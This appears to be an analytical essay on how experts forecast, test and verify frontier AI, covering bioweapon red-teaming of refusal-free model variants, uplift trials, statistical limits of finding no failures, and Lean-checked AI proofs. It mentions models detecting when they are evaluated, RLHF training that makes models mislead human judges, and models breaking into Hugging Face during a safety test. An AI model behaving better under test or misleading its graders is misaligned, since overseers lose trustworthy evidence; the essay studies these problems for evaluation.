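In August 2025, Todd joined a forecasting panel and predicted that AI would reach 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, a higher forecast than most of the panel made. Models reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026. Todd explains that it was unclear in early 2025 whether a recent acceleration would last, and describes often forecasting about halfway between the old trend and the new one. If other forecasters saw the same ambiguous trend and compromised in the same way, shared evidence would explain part of their common error.

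Biologists made a similar mistake about AI's abilities in their own field. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI had certain abilities. One of these was matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, which the median respondent expected only after 2030. When the researchers then tested models against virologists, OpenAI's o3 had already reached that level, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. A panel that relied on this consensus to advise on safeguards would have planned for a danger several years away, when AI already had the ability.

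Experts can overestimate AI as well as underestimate it. In a randomized trial in mid-2025, some participants attempted three core laboratory tasks with help from AI, and others with only the internet. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the median forecaster expected 27% of the AI group to succeed, but 5% did. For the internet group, the median forecast was 12%, and 7% succeeded. Superforecasters were more accurate than the biosecurity and virology experts.

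The two biology studies suggest that experts underestimated how well models would do on a test and overestimated how much the models would help a novice in the lab. Because these errors run in opposite directions, adding half a point to every expert's risk rating would not correct both. It would be better to ask experts for specific predictions before each experiment, so that organisers can learn which kinds of question experts tend to get wrong together.

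### Does a more varied panel help?

In theory, variety can be worth more than accuracy. Broomell and Budescu set out a formula by the psychologist Robin Hogarth for how well a panel's average rating tracks the truth. If r is the experts' average correlation with the truth and c their average correlation with one another, the average of n ratings correlates with the truth at

r × √n / √(1 + (n − 1)c)

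Suppose three experts' ratings each correlate at 0.6 with the truth and at 0.7 with one another. The average of their ratings correlates at 0.67 with the truth. Adding a fourth expert of the same kind raises this to 0.68. Adding a weaker expert from a different background instead, whose ratings correlate at 0.5 with the truth but only 0.3 with those of the others, raises it to 0.73. An organiser who fills every place with the most accurate candidate available may therefore end up with a worse panel.

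It is hard to say which backgrounds bring independent errors. The specialists and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had very different expertise, yet the two groups erred in the same direction as each other on both AI and climate technology. The specialists predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Averaging the two forecasts would have given $4.00, which is further from the actual cost than the superforecasters' forecast.

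In Todd's comparison, the heads of AI companies were the group that mostly erred on the optimistic side, though only slightly. Todd finds that allowing six to 18 months for what they promised in six would have worked fairly well. They have an obvious commercial interest in promising a lot, but a participant with such an interest can still make a group's average more accurate if the others lean the opposite way.

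Forecasting errors show up once the outcome is known, but when a panel searches a model for faults, the ones everyone missed stay unknown unless somebody else finds them. Organisers could estimate how much two panels overlap by having them examine the same model separately. If each finds 20 faults and 18 are the same, either few faults remain or both panels are looking in the same places, and the organisers can't tell which from the count alone. Planting faults that only the organisers know about would help them find out, at least for the kinds of fault they think of planting.

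### What the tests leave out

A group of question writers can also share a blind spot about what is worth testing. If each of 50 writers independently has a 5% chance of covering a given kind of work, the chance that all 50 leave it out is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. If the organisers recruit only from professions that know nothing about that work, the chance is close to 100%, even if they hire 5,000 people.

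Mercor, which sells benchmarks, mapped benchmark coverage of US occupations and found that 208 of 923 have a task with at least five benchmark prompts. Those 208 all fall within 16 of the 22 broad job families. Only 924 of 18,797 individual tasks, or about 5%, are covered, and Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage. Even among scientific occupations, only 15 of 60 are covered.

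Benchmarks cover lawyers' tasks heavily but include hardly any tasks done by legal secretaries and court clerks, who work in the same industry and whose work is about as exposed to AI. Coverage is generally better for occupations with a larger total wage bill. Commercial demand probably explains much of this, but it affects the results just as if the experts had overlooked the work. A model could make serious errors in filing court documents while every legal benchmark showed it improving.

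The map exaggerates some gaps because it omits saturated benchmarks and question-and-answer tests. Mercor also limited the number of benchmarks in each job family and used an AI model to match the prompts to occupations. It calls the results provisional and acknowledges that an incomplete list makes coverage look lower than it is.

Humanity's Last Exam is one of the question sets the map leaves out, and its organisers recruited unusually widely. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2026), the version of their paper in *Nature*, reports contributors from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries. Those countries are represented very unevenly. Of the first 42 institutions in the paper's list of affiliations, 28 are in the United States, Canada or the United Kingdom, and one is in Asia. The list follows the order of the authors'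 names, so later entries may be more varied.

Mathematics makes up 41% of the questions, while the humanities and social sciences together make up 9%. A model that improves by 10 points in mathematics therefore gains 4.1 points overall, compared with 0.9 for the same improvement in the humanities and social sciences. The organisers also required every question to be in English. This made reviewing practical, but the exam cannot show whether a model that reasons well in English makes more mistakes in Bengali or Swahili.

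In mathematics, narrow recruitment affects which questions get asked more than whether the answers are right, because a theorem is equally true in every country. In medicine and law, it can affect both. For example, physicians trained in American hospitals might all agree that a reply should send a patient for a scan, while a physician who knows Rwandan primary care might fail the same reply because the nearest scanner is a day's journey away.

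## What can a small team of experts find when it tests a model for danger?

A few experts can prove that a model is dangerous with one convincing example, such as a weapons plan that other specialists judge workable. Proving that a model is safe is much harder. A team that finds no danger may have missed it because the testers had too little time, poor access to the model or a shared blind spot.

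### From invitation to release decision

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, describes one such exercise. The company invited more than a dozen specialists in biology, including virologists, immunologists and biosecurity researchers, and two specialists in chemical weapons defence. They worked with a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests. Refusals can hide what a model is capable of. When SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks, examined GPT-5.5 before release, it found that two older models refused 35 to 90% of the questions on two of its tests, yet scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the questions they answered.

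Because red-teaming takes a long time, Anthropic gave the experts an earlier snapshot of Mythos Preview and relied on automated tests to confirm that the final version had comparable abilities. Each expert tried to develop a catastrophic scenario with the model's help, from the first idea to the use of the weapon. Biological scenarios had to be far worse than COVID-19, and chemical ones had to cause more than 3,000 casualties. The experts rated the model on the same uplift and feasibility scales that Anthropic later used for Mythos 5.1, and on eight abilities in which earlier models had fallen short. Anthropic's specialists wrote up the findings, colleagues commented on them, and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer then decided what they meant for its risk assessment.

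In April, Anthropic also published a rule for interpreting the scores. A median uplift of 2 or more would be a meaningful sign that the model could help people with basic technical training make known weapons. A score of 4 from at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, would be a sign that the model might cross the CB-2 threshold for novel weapons. The median was 2, two biologists gave a 3, and nobody gave a 4. Mowshowitz had found this kind of number missing in November.

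The rule's weakness is that five of the 13 experts would have to give a 4, even though they have different specialties. If the model matched the world's best in just one branch of virology, perhaps only one or two of them would notice. Because an attacker needs only one route to a weapon, a single 4 should arguably be enough to bring in more specialists from that expert's branch.

Outside organisations run similar exercises. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers a model that OpenAI released to a limited set of trusted organisations on 26 June 2026. OpenAI switched off its biological content filters for the testers and gave them a variant trained without refusals. SecureBio ran four tests of knowledge and three of practical computer work. Its specialists in virology, molecular biology and bioinformatics then explored the model by hand. GPT-5.6 Sol beat every human expert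 on all four knowledge tests. It gave the specialists meaningful help in open-ended work, but they still had to supply judgment and perspective.

### What specialists notice that others miss

The experts who tested Mythos Preview consistently built largely feasible scenarios. Anthropic also gave the model to ten biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons or defence, for up to 16 hours. None produced a plan that graders considered both heavily aided by the model and likely to succeed. Even the best plans had technical gaps, which specialists found but a layperson would probably have missed.

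Expertise also helps testers draw out dangerous material. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked some of its science fellows to join the red-teaming. The model contributed a lot to their designs, but the fellows found they needed their subject knowledge to phrase questions that got useful answers.

Several experts who tested Mythos Preview concluded that the model helped most where the user knew least. One cautioned that this might partly reflect how hard it is to recognise errors outside one's own field. The caution also applies to the experts' ratings, because a virologist who rates the chemistry in a plan is close to a layperson.

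Automated tests can both overstate and understate danger. The refusal-free variant of GPT-5.6 Sol set a record on a test of getting past DNA order screening. SecureBio recognised the method as already known and inconvenient for an attacker to use in practice, so the score overstated the threat. But when the specialists talked to the model without its outer safeguards, its replies occasionally included hazardous information, such as an analysis of the pandemic potential of different mutations. A knowledge test would only have counted a correct analysis as a right answer.

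Automated search can try far more attacks than people can. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours, or about 80 years on a single chip, to look for universal ways around GPT-5.6's safeguards, alongside the work of human experts and outside testers. But someone still has to decide which of the model's replies would help an attacker, and in biology that takes a specialist.

### Trials with and without a model

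A red-teamer's uplift score is an opinion about how much the model helped, whereas a controlled trial measures the help by comparing people who have the model with similar people who don't. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* uses "uplift" in the trial sense, to mean a change in human performance attributable to AI access.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the trial whose success rates forecasters overestimated, is the largest public trial in a biology laboratory. Its 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little laboratory experience and worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the leading models of the time, without safety filters, and the other 76 had only the internet.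 Five tasks together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The assessors did not know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 participants with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. The trial used up to 24,000 hours of participants' time and ended with nine completions, which is too few to conclude much. By the usual formula, it would have needed about 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

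Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they finished about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned analysis. The trial tested models from mid-2025, which are much weaker than those of late 2026.

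AI seems to help more when the work is done on a computer. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a study in which AI made 57 novices 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks. Older models helped less, even with this kind of work. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), OpenAI found at most a mild, non-significant benefit from GPT-4 among 100 people, and the research institute RAND found no significant difference in viability between attack plans made with and without AI.

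Developers' own trials are usually much smaller. To test Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave biologists with doctorates 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical errors, any one of which would guarantee failure.

| Who wrote the protocols | Number | Average critical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
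| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

The Mythos Preview group did significantly better than a control group of six people who had only the internet, but nobody produced a complete protocol. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 errors notable. The group using the newer Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than the group using Opus 4.5, perhaps by chance, or because the Opus 4.5 group could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three. The model working alone did about as well as biologists using it, so the biologists may have added little.

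A small trial can also lack a control group. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), 20 people spent five hours planning, on paper, how to reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus. Ten used Beam and ten used another model, Kimi K3 Max Reasoning. Two Kimi users scored a total of 66 points, one Beam user scored 4, and the other 17 people scored zero, so the averages were 6.6 for Kimi and 0.4 for Beam. Beam's developers mention a significant outlier and conclude that neither model materially helps novices. But nobody worked without a model, so the trial could not measure uplift. The outlier also deserves more attention than the average, because one capable attacker is enough to cause harm.

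Some exercises rely on people's opinions instead of a control group. Mowshowitz quotes results for Mythos 5.2 from two scenarios with 16 participants each. In one, 13 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, and in the other, 14 said so. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days. The laboratory trial gives a reason to distrust such opinions, because as it went on, people without AI became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while people with AI became less convinced that it did.

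### What does it mean when experts find nothing?

Suppose that a model gives dangerous help with probability p on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that n attempts produce no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If p were any higher, the testers would have had a more than 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

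If ten experts each try 200 times to make a model fail and it never does, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/2,000, or 0.15%. At that rate, the model would fail 1.5 million times in a billion uses. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the test can't show that. To lower the bound to one in a million, the experts would need to make three million attempts without the model failing. At ten minutes per attempt and $100 an hour, that would cost $50 million.

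The bound is far looser for expert ratings because each expert gives only one. If 13 experts rated Mythos Preview and none gave it a 4, up to 21% of comparable experts might still have done so. This figure comes from the exact formula, since the 3/n shortcut is slightly too high for small samples.

All these figures are calculated as if the attempts were a random sample of future use. But experts deliberately ask for the worst things they can think of, so the bound can be much too high for ordinary use. If only one use in 1,000 resembles what the experts tried, and the other uses are harmless, the 0.15% bound becomes 1,500 failures in a billion uses.

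The bound can also be much too low. If the 2,000 attempts are variations on 20 ideas, they may provide little more evidence than 20 independent attempts, and the bound rises to about 15%. If the experts recognise only half of the dangerous replies, the bound doubles. A model may also behave better in the test than afterwards, because models have begun to detect when they are being evaluated, as Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the testing organisation METR, told Axios in July 2026 (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists this kind of awareness among the reasons why observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability.

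Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt has a 0.15% chance of success, someone who makes 500 independent attempts has a 53% chance of succeeding at least once, and can then pass the method on. OpenAI accounts for this in some of its safeguard tests by counting the model as successful only if it withstands every attempt in a series.

A developer that wants to know how often a model fails in ordinary use should sample ordinary use. Expert probing is better for finding out whether a serious failure is possible at all. In that search, the variety of ideas the experts try matters more than the number of attempts.

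### Days instead of weeks

Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a model before its release, down from weeks. SecureBio, for instance, had pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. Researchers often share a single connection to the model, with a usage cap.

The cap on requests can matter as much as the deadline. Suppose five organisations share a connection that allows 1,000 requests an hour, so each gets 200. A test in which the model works through a long task might need 400 requests, which would take one organisation two hours. Running day and night for a week, it could complete 84 such tests. Even if it saw no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would still be about 3.6%.

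Some results also come only after a model's first users have access to it. SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol's biological safeguards only after the limited release in June. The safeguards stopped 66% of high-risk requests, while the best models on that test refuse more than 90%.

One remedy is for outsiders to test models during training, as Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues, because a model can do harm before its release. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test. But early testers may examine a different model from the one the public gets. METR (2026) based its observations of Mythos 5.2 on an early snapshot and completed them on 23 September, nearly seven weeks before publishing them. It had access through the model's programming interface. Its finding that the model was a substantial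 step above Fable 5.1 rested mainly on one research task and on what Anthropic shared in a questionnaire and an interview. Developers grant such access voluntarily, so testers can't insist on more.

Some security tests also require buying information about unpublished software flaws. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder version of a popular benchmark, in which models must find and exploit serious flaws that nobody has published. He would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million, or 15 to 30 times the basic cost of grading one model on 220 professional tasks. A flaw also stops being a secret test once the software's maker learns of it and fixes it, but if the evaluator keeps quiet, the software's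 users remain exposed. One AI company suggested to Canal that its model could find new flaws on the open internet instead, which would avoid the purchase but turn the test into an attack on real systems.

### Who can take part and who can check

Secrecy shrinks the pool of testers further. A developer can't advertise openly for people to test weapons scenarios, because it has to trust them with a model that doesn't refuse and with whatever that model produces. It therefore tends to recruit from biodefence and from organisations it already knows. These people are more likely to have similar training, and capable outsiders have few ways to join.

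Secrecy also makes the results hard to check. Anthropic's September system card charts every expert's rating of Mythos 5.1 as a dot but, for good reason, doesn't show the scenario behind each one. Readers can't tell whether the chemist who gave a 0 asked poor questions or was the only one to notice that the model's chemistry was wrong. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) was also published only in redacted form, in August.

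Outsiders found the wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam because the questions were public. A red-team report on weapons can't get that kind of scrutiny. A developer could instead give the full transcripts, in confidence, to a second group of specialists who had not seen the first group's scores. This would show how much the verdict depended on the choice of specialists, though it would take more time from the few people qualified to do the work.

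## Can experts judge a model that outperforms them?

A second group of specialists can correct the first only if someone in it recognises the mistakes. This is harder to assume now that models beat specialists on many of the tests that specialists wrote. GPT-6 Astra leads human experts by 15 points on GPQA Diamond. *Virology Capabilities Test (VCT)* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the virology test that Mythos 5.1 passed so easily, matched the troubleshooting questions to each virologist's own specialty. The virologists still had a low average score, about half that of OpenAI's o3.

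Models improved even faster in mathematics. Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a set of original problems in several tiers of difficulty. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra also solved the one problem that no earlier model had solved, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

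The authors of these questions could still mark them, since they knew the answers in advance. For an open research problem, or for most professional advice, there is no such answer to compare with. Suppose an expert grades yes-or-no questions by working out an answer and marking the model wrong whenever the two differ. If the model is right with probability a, the expert with probability e, and their errors are independent, the model's measured score is

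a × e + (1 − a) × (1 − e)

A model that is right 95% of the time scores 77% when an expert who is right 80% of the time grades it against their own answers. The expert marks the model wrong whenever they disagree, even though the model is right in 83% of those cases. Improving the model to 99% accuracy would raise its score by only 2.4 points, and a perfect model would score 80%, the expert's own accuracy. To grade more accurately, the expert has to examine the model's reasons as well as its answer.

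### When is checking easier than solving?

Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while with pencil and paper. Checking that 83 × 97 works takes a few seconds. Most computer scientists believe that many problems have a gap of this kind, though nobody has proved it. (This is the question known as P versus NP.)

Checking stays easy when an answer comes with evidence that the checker can test piece by piece. For example, anyone can check two proposed factors of a number by multiplying them. A proposed shortest route through 50 cities is harder to check, because measuring its length is easy but confirming that no shorter route exists can take a large search. Similarly, a physician evaluating a claim that one treatment is best for a patient can check the dose and look for dangerous interactions, but also has to consider treatments that the model didn't mention.

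In mathematics, a counterexample can be much easier to check than a general claim. In early December 2026, OpenAI posted six papers against the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which holds that any smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere is equivalent to the ordinary one. With them was a computer-checkable proof that one exotic sphere, meaning an exception to this rule, exists. One exception is enough to refute the conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that the papers also make broader claims, including that infinitely many such spheres exist, which the computer check doesn't cover.

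The longer a proof is, the more likely a human checker is to miss a fatal error, even when each step is simple. If a careful reader misses a fatal error on one page in 1,000, a 500-page proof has about a 61% chance of having no fatal errors left after checking. At 60,000 pages, the chance is practically zero.

### Judging answers one could not have produced

Researchers have tested this by giving human judges less information than the AI. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) asked people to choose between two answers to questions about stories they weren't allowed to read. Without help, they were right 60% of the time. When two models that had read the story argued for opposite answers, and a program confirmed which of their quotations were genuine, people were right 88% of the time. One of the models was always defending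 the correct answer, which an evaluator of real advice can't count on.

Help from a model trained to please people can make their judgments worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used a standard method to train models to win human approval, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge each answer. The training made the models more convincing but no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for questions about long texts and by 18 points for computer programs.

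OpenAI tried giving reviewers an AI critic. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports that the critic found more faults in AI-written code than paid human reviewers did, but it also invented some. Reviewers who worked with the critic found about as many real faults as the critic did alone and reported fewer invented ones.

All three experiments used models far weaker than those of late 2026. The results suggest that people can judge work beyond their own ability when they are given something small enough to verify, such as a quotation or a line of code that fails. They also suggest that people judge poorly when they have limited time and the wrong answer is fluent.

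### Who can read 722 manuscripts?

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 open problems. It withdrew three of them the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

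Three out of 722 is a small share, but the count was made after one day, so it depends on how much people had read by then. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 14 more papers that needed repairs by 10 October, which they consider normal at the frontier of the subject. OpenAI reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and settled special cases of another 27%. Only 78 of the results are counterexamples, so checking most of the rest means following a general argument.

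Even specialists find many of the papers hard to follow. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, describes a senior colleague who looked up the solution to one of his favourite problems and said that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin" (quoted in theHigherGeometer, 2026). *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) calls most of the write-ups impenetrable, but some of the mathematics astonishing and important.

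Some results have very few suitable readers. In a signed reaction in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer recognised a favourite trick of his in the solutions to two of the problems. The trick replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long periods. He had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended that work. These three can presumably follow that step faster than anyone else, but the two problems are in very different areas, so each solution may also need a reader who knows the problem.

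The most important result in the release was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The best available experts read the proof, including Maksym Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn, whose techniques it uses. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) describes them and other number theorists as starting to get answers 13 days after the release. That is quick, since checking a major proof usually takes months, as Yates (2026) notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

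Checking a proof can take more than a decade. Harald Helfgott, a number theorist in France, announced a proof in 2013 that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. Readers found problems and he believed he had fixed them, but the argument grew to more than 500 pages. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that a computer-checked version confirmed the proof in November 2026.

Human checking also costs far more than producing AI proofs. If two specialists each spent two weeks on a result at $100 an hour, checking it would take 160 hours and cost $16,000. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each result used $100 to $1,000 of computing, so checking it would cost 16 to 160 times as much as finding it. Checking all 372 problems would take about 30 working years. Even with enough money for that work, it would be limited by the number of people who know Sauer's trick.

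Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton, computer scientists who have argued since the 1970s that proof is a social process, see this as the main danger. They maintain that a theorem becomes accepted after people have read, criticised and used it, and that people have limited attention for this. They call the October release "industrial pollution" in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026). They are right that attention is limited, but part of the checking no longer requires human attention.

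### What a proof checker does

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check it. A person or an AI writes a formal statement of the theorem and a proof broken into elementary steps. A small program called the kernel then checks whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, regardless of who wrote the proof or whether anyone finds it convincing. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) presents this as an answer to a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, where no researcher can personally verify every result.

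Until recently, few people translated long proofs into Lean because it was so slow, but AI has made it much faster. In September 2026, Anthropic's Claude formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and Quanta Magazine reports that by November the company could do it in 30 hours. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how any mathematician with a subscription to a frontier model can verify their own papers. Mathematicians can therefore remove many errors before asking a scarce specialist to read the paper.

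Formalisation has also exposed errors that human readers missed. The startup Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof runs to tens of thousands of pages, and found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. Experts had read and relied on this literature for decades, so they had evidently got the main result right but missed many errors in the details.

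About 45% of OpenAI's October papers came with some Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, the blog of Kevin Buzzard, a formalisation expert at Imperial College London. None of the three withdrawn papers did. Papers with Lean code may be less likely to be withdrawn, but three papers are too few to prove much.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper explaining it. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports Alpöge's estimate that a written version would be 60,000 pages long. Someone who checked ten pages a day, 250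 days a year, would need 24 years to finish.

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), using four criteria from Buzzard's blog. Mathlib is the main library of mathematics in Lean, and experts review what goes into it.

| Question | How the communities answered it |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean? | Experts had already vetted it as part of Mathlib |
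| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same raw proof |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared its theorem with Mathlib's |
| Is the proof valid? | Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it |

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, logged each check on the day of the release. One checker verified the whole proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and another took just under 28 minutes on 80. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, a tool from the company whose model had found the proof. Readers don't have to trust that tool, because anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can download the files and repeat the run.

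Proof checkers can have bugs too, and a past bug in Lean could have let a false proof through. Using several checkers helps, as a varied panel does, because one can catch an error that another misses, provided their authors didn't all make the same mistake. Two of the checkers also come with a formal proof, based on set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. That formal proof could be wrong only through a very unlikely combination of faults.

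### What people still have to confirm

No program can tell whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Someone might state it in Lean using the natural numbers. In Lean these include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so that version is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, so a person has to notice the mistake.

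For the Riemann hypothesis, this part of the work was unusually small. Mathlib's two-line statement is that wherever the zeta function is zero, except at the negative even numbers, the real part of the input is ½. It also excludes the number 1, where the function is undefined but Lean assigns it a value. A number theorist can read this in a minute or two. The definition of the zeta function was already in Mathlib, so nobody could have tailored it to the proof. Sutherland confirmed that the Mathlib files used were identical to the official ones.

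Other theorems are much harder to state. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. At two minutes a line, checking them would take a specialist about 187 hours. Buzzard says the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it.

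This is good evidence against definitions that make the theorem false, as in the Fermat example, because no valid proof of a false theorem will compile. It is little evidence against definitions that make the theorem weaker and easier to prove. The classification theorem is, roughly, that every finite simple group is on a certain list. If a definition accidentally let extra groups onto the list, the proof would still compile.

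The formal statement can also differ from the paper's main claim. Xena found that for about 38 of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered everything, but someone who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume it did.

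So human experts now only have to read definitions and compare a formal theorem with an informal claim, while the machine handles the 17 million lines. Their work still requires knowing both the subject and Lean, and few people do, so AI systems could produce formal statements faster than those people can vet them.

### Correct, but is it any good?

Ten days after the Riemann proof, nobody had read all of it. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Mathematicians are trying to understand why. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, offers a 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, that reduces the result to thirteen hypotheses but doesn't prove them. A shortened Lean proof of 76,000 lines appeared on 25 November and also passed his checks. Holtz (2026), in *The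 Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gives a short derivation but leaves out one crucial bound.

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof must be something people can share and understand, so the Lean file doesn't qualify. They concede that mathematicians' own proofs are often incomplete and contain small mistakes. Their definition captures much of what mathematicians want from a proof, but it is less useful for evaluating a model. Whether the model can establish a true theorem that people could not is a separate question, and the checkers answered it. Avigad and colleagues make a similar distinction for the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics, which OpenAI's AI solved in September. The written proof is mostly incomprehensible, but the Lean version leaves little doubt that the solution is correct.

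Judging quality still depends on human understanding. Dunn could call the quasi-Riemann proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas" only because specialists had analyzed it. A compiler could not have shown that the proof introduced no new concepts. Avigad and colleagues also describe a sphere-packing project in which an AI company's code was formally correct and would have received full marks in an evaluation that counted only verified theorems, but the mathematicians found it easier to discard the code and start again than to clean it up.

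### Fields without a proof checker

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between how well AI performs on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. This is probably because developers can train a model on millions of problems when a program marks the answers, but not when a physician or lawyer has to mark each one.

Grading errors may also account for some of the gap. By the formula at the start of this section, a grader who is right 80% of the time records only 60% of any real improvement, while a proof checker records all of it. If one model improved in mathematics and another improved equally in medicine, the medical model would appear to have improved less. Researchers could estimate the size of this effect by having experts grade work that a program can also check, without showing them the program's results.

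Medical advice can be checked against patient outcomes, but they are slow and noisy. A single case is weak evidence, since patients can recover after bad advice or die after good advice. If 80% of patients recover under ordinary care and 82% would recover if their doctors followed a model's advice, a trial would need about 6,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. By the time it ended, the developer would probably have replaced the model.

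In law, a program can confirm that a cited case exists and is quoted accurately, but not that the case governs the client's situation or that the model found the strongest argument. Most legal advice is never tested in court. Clients settle or change their plans, and the lawyer who graded the advice never learns whether it was right.

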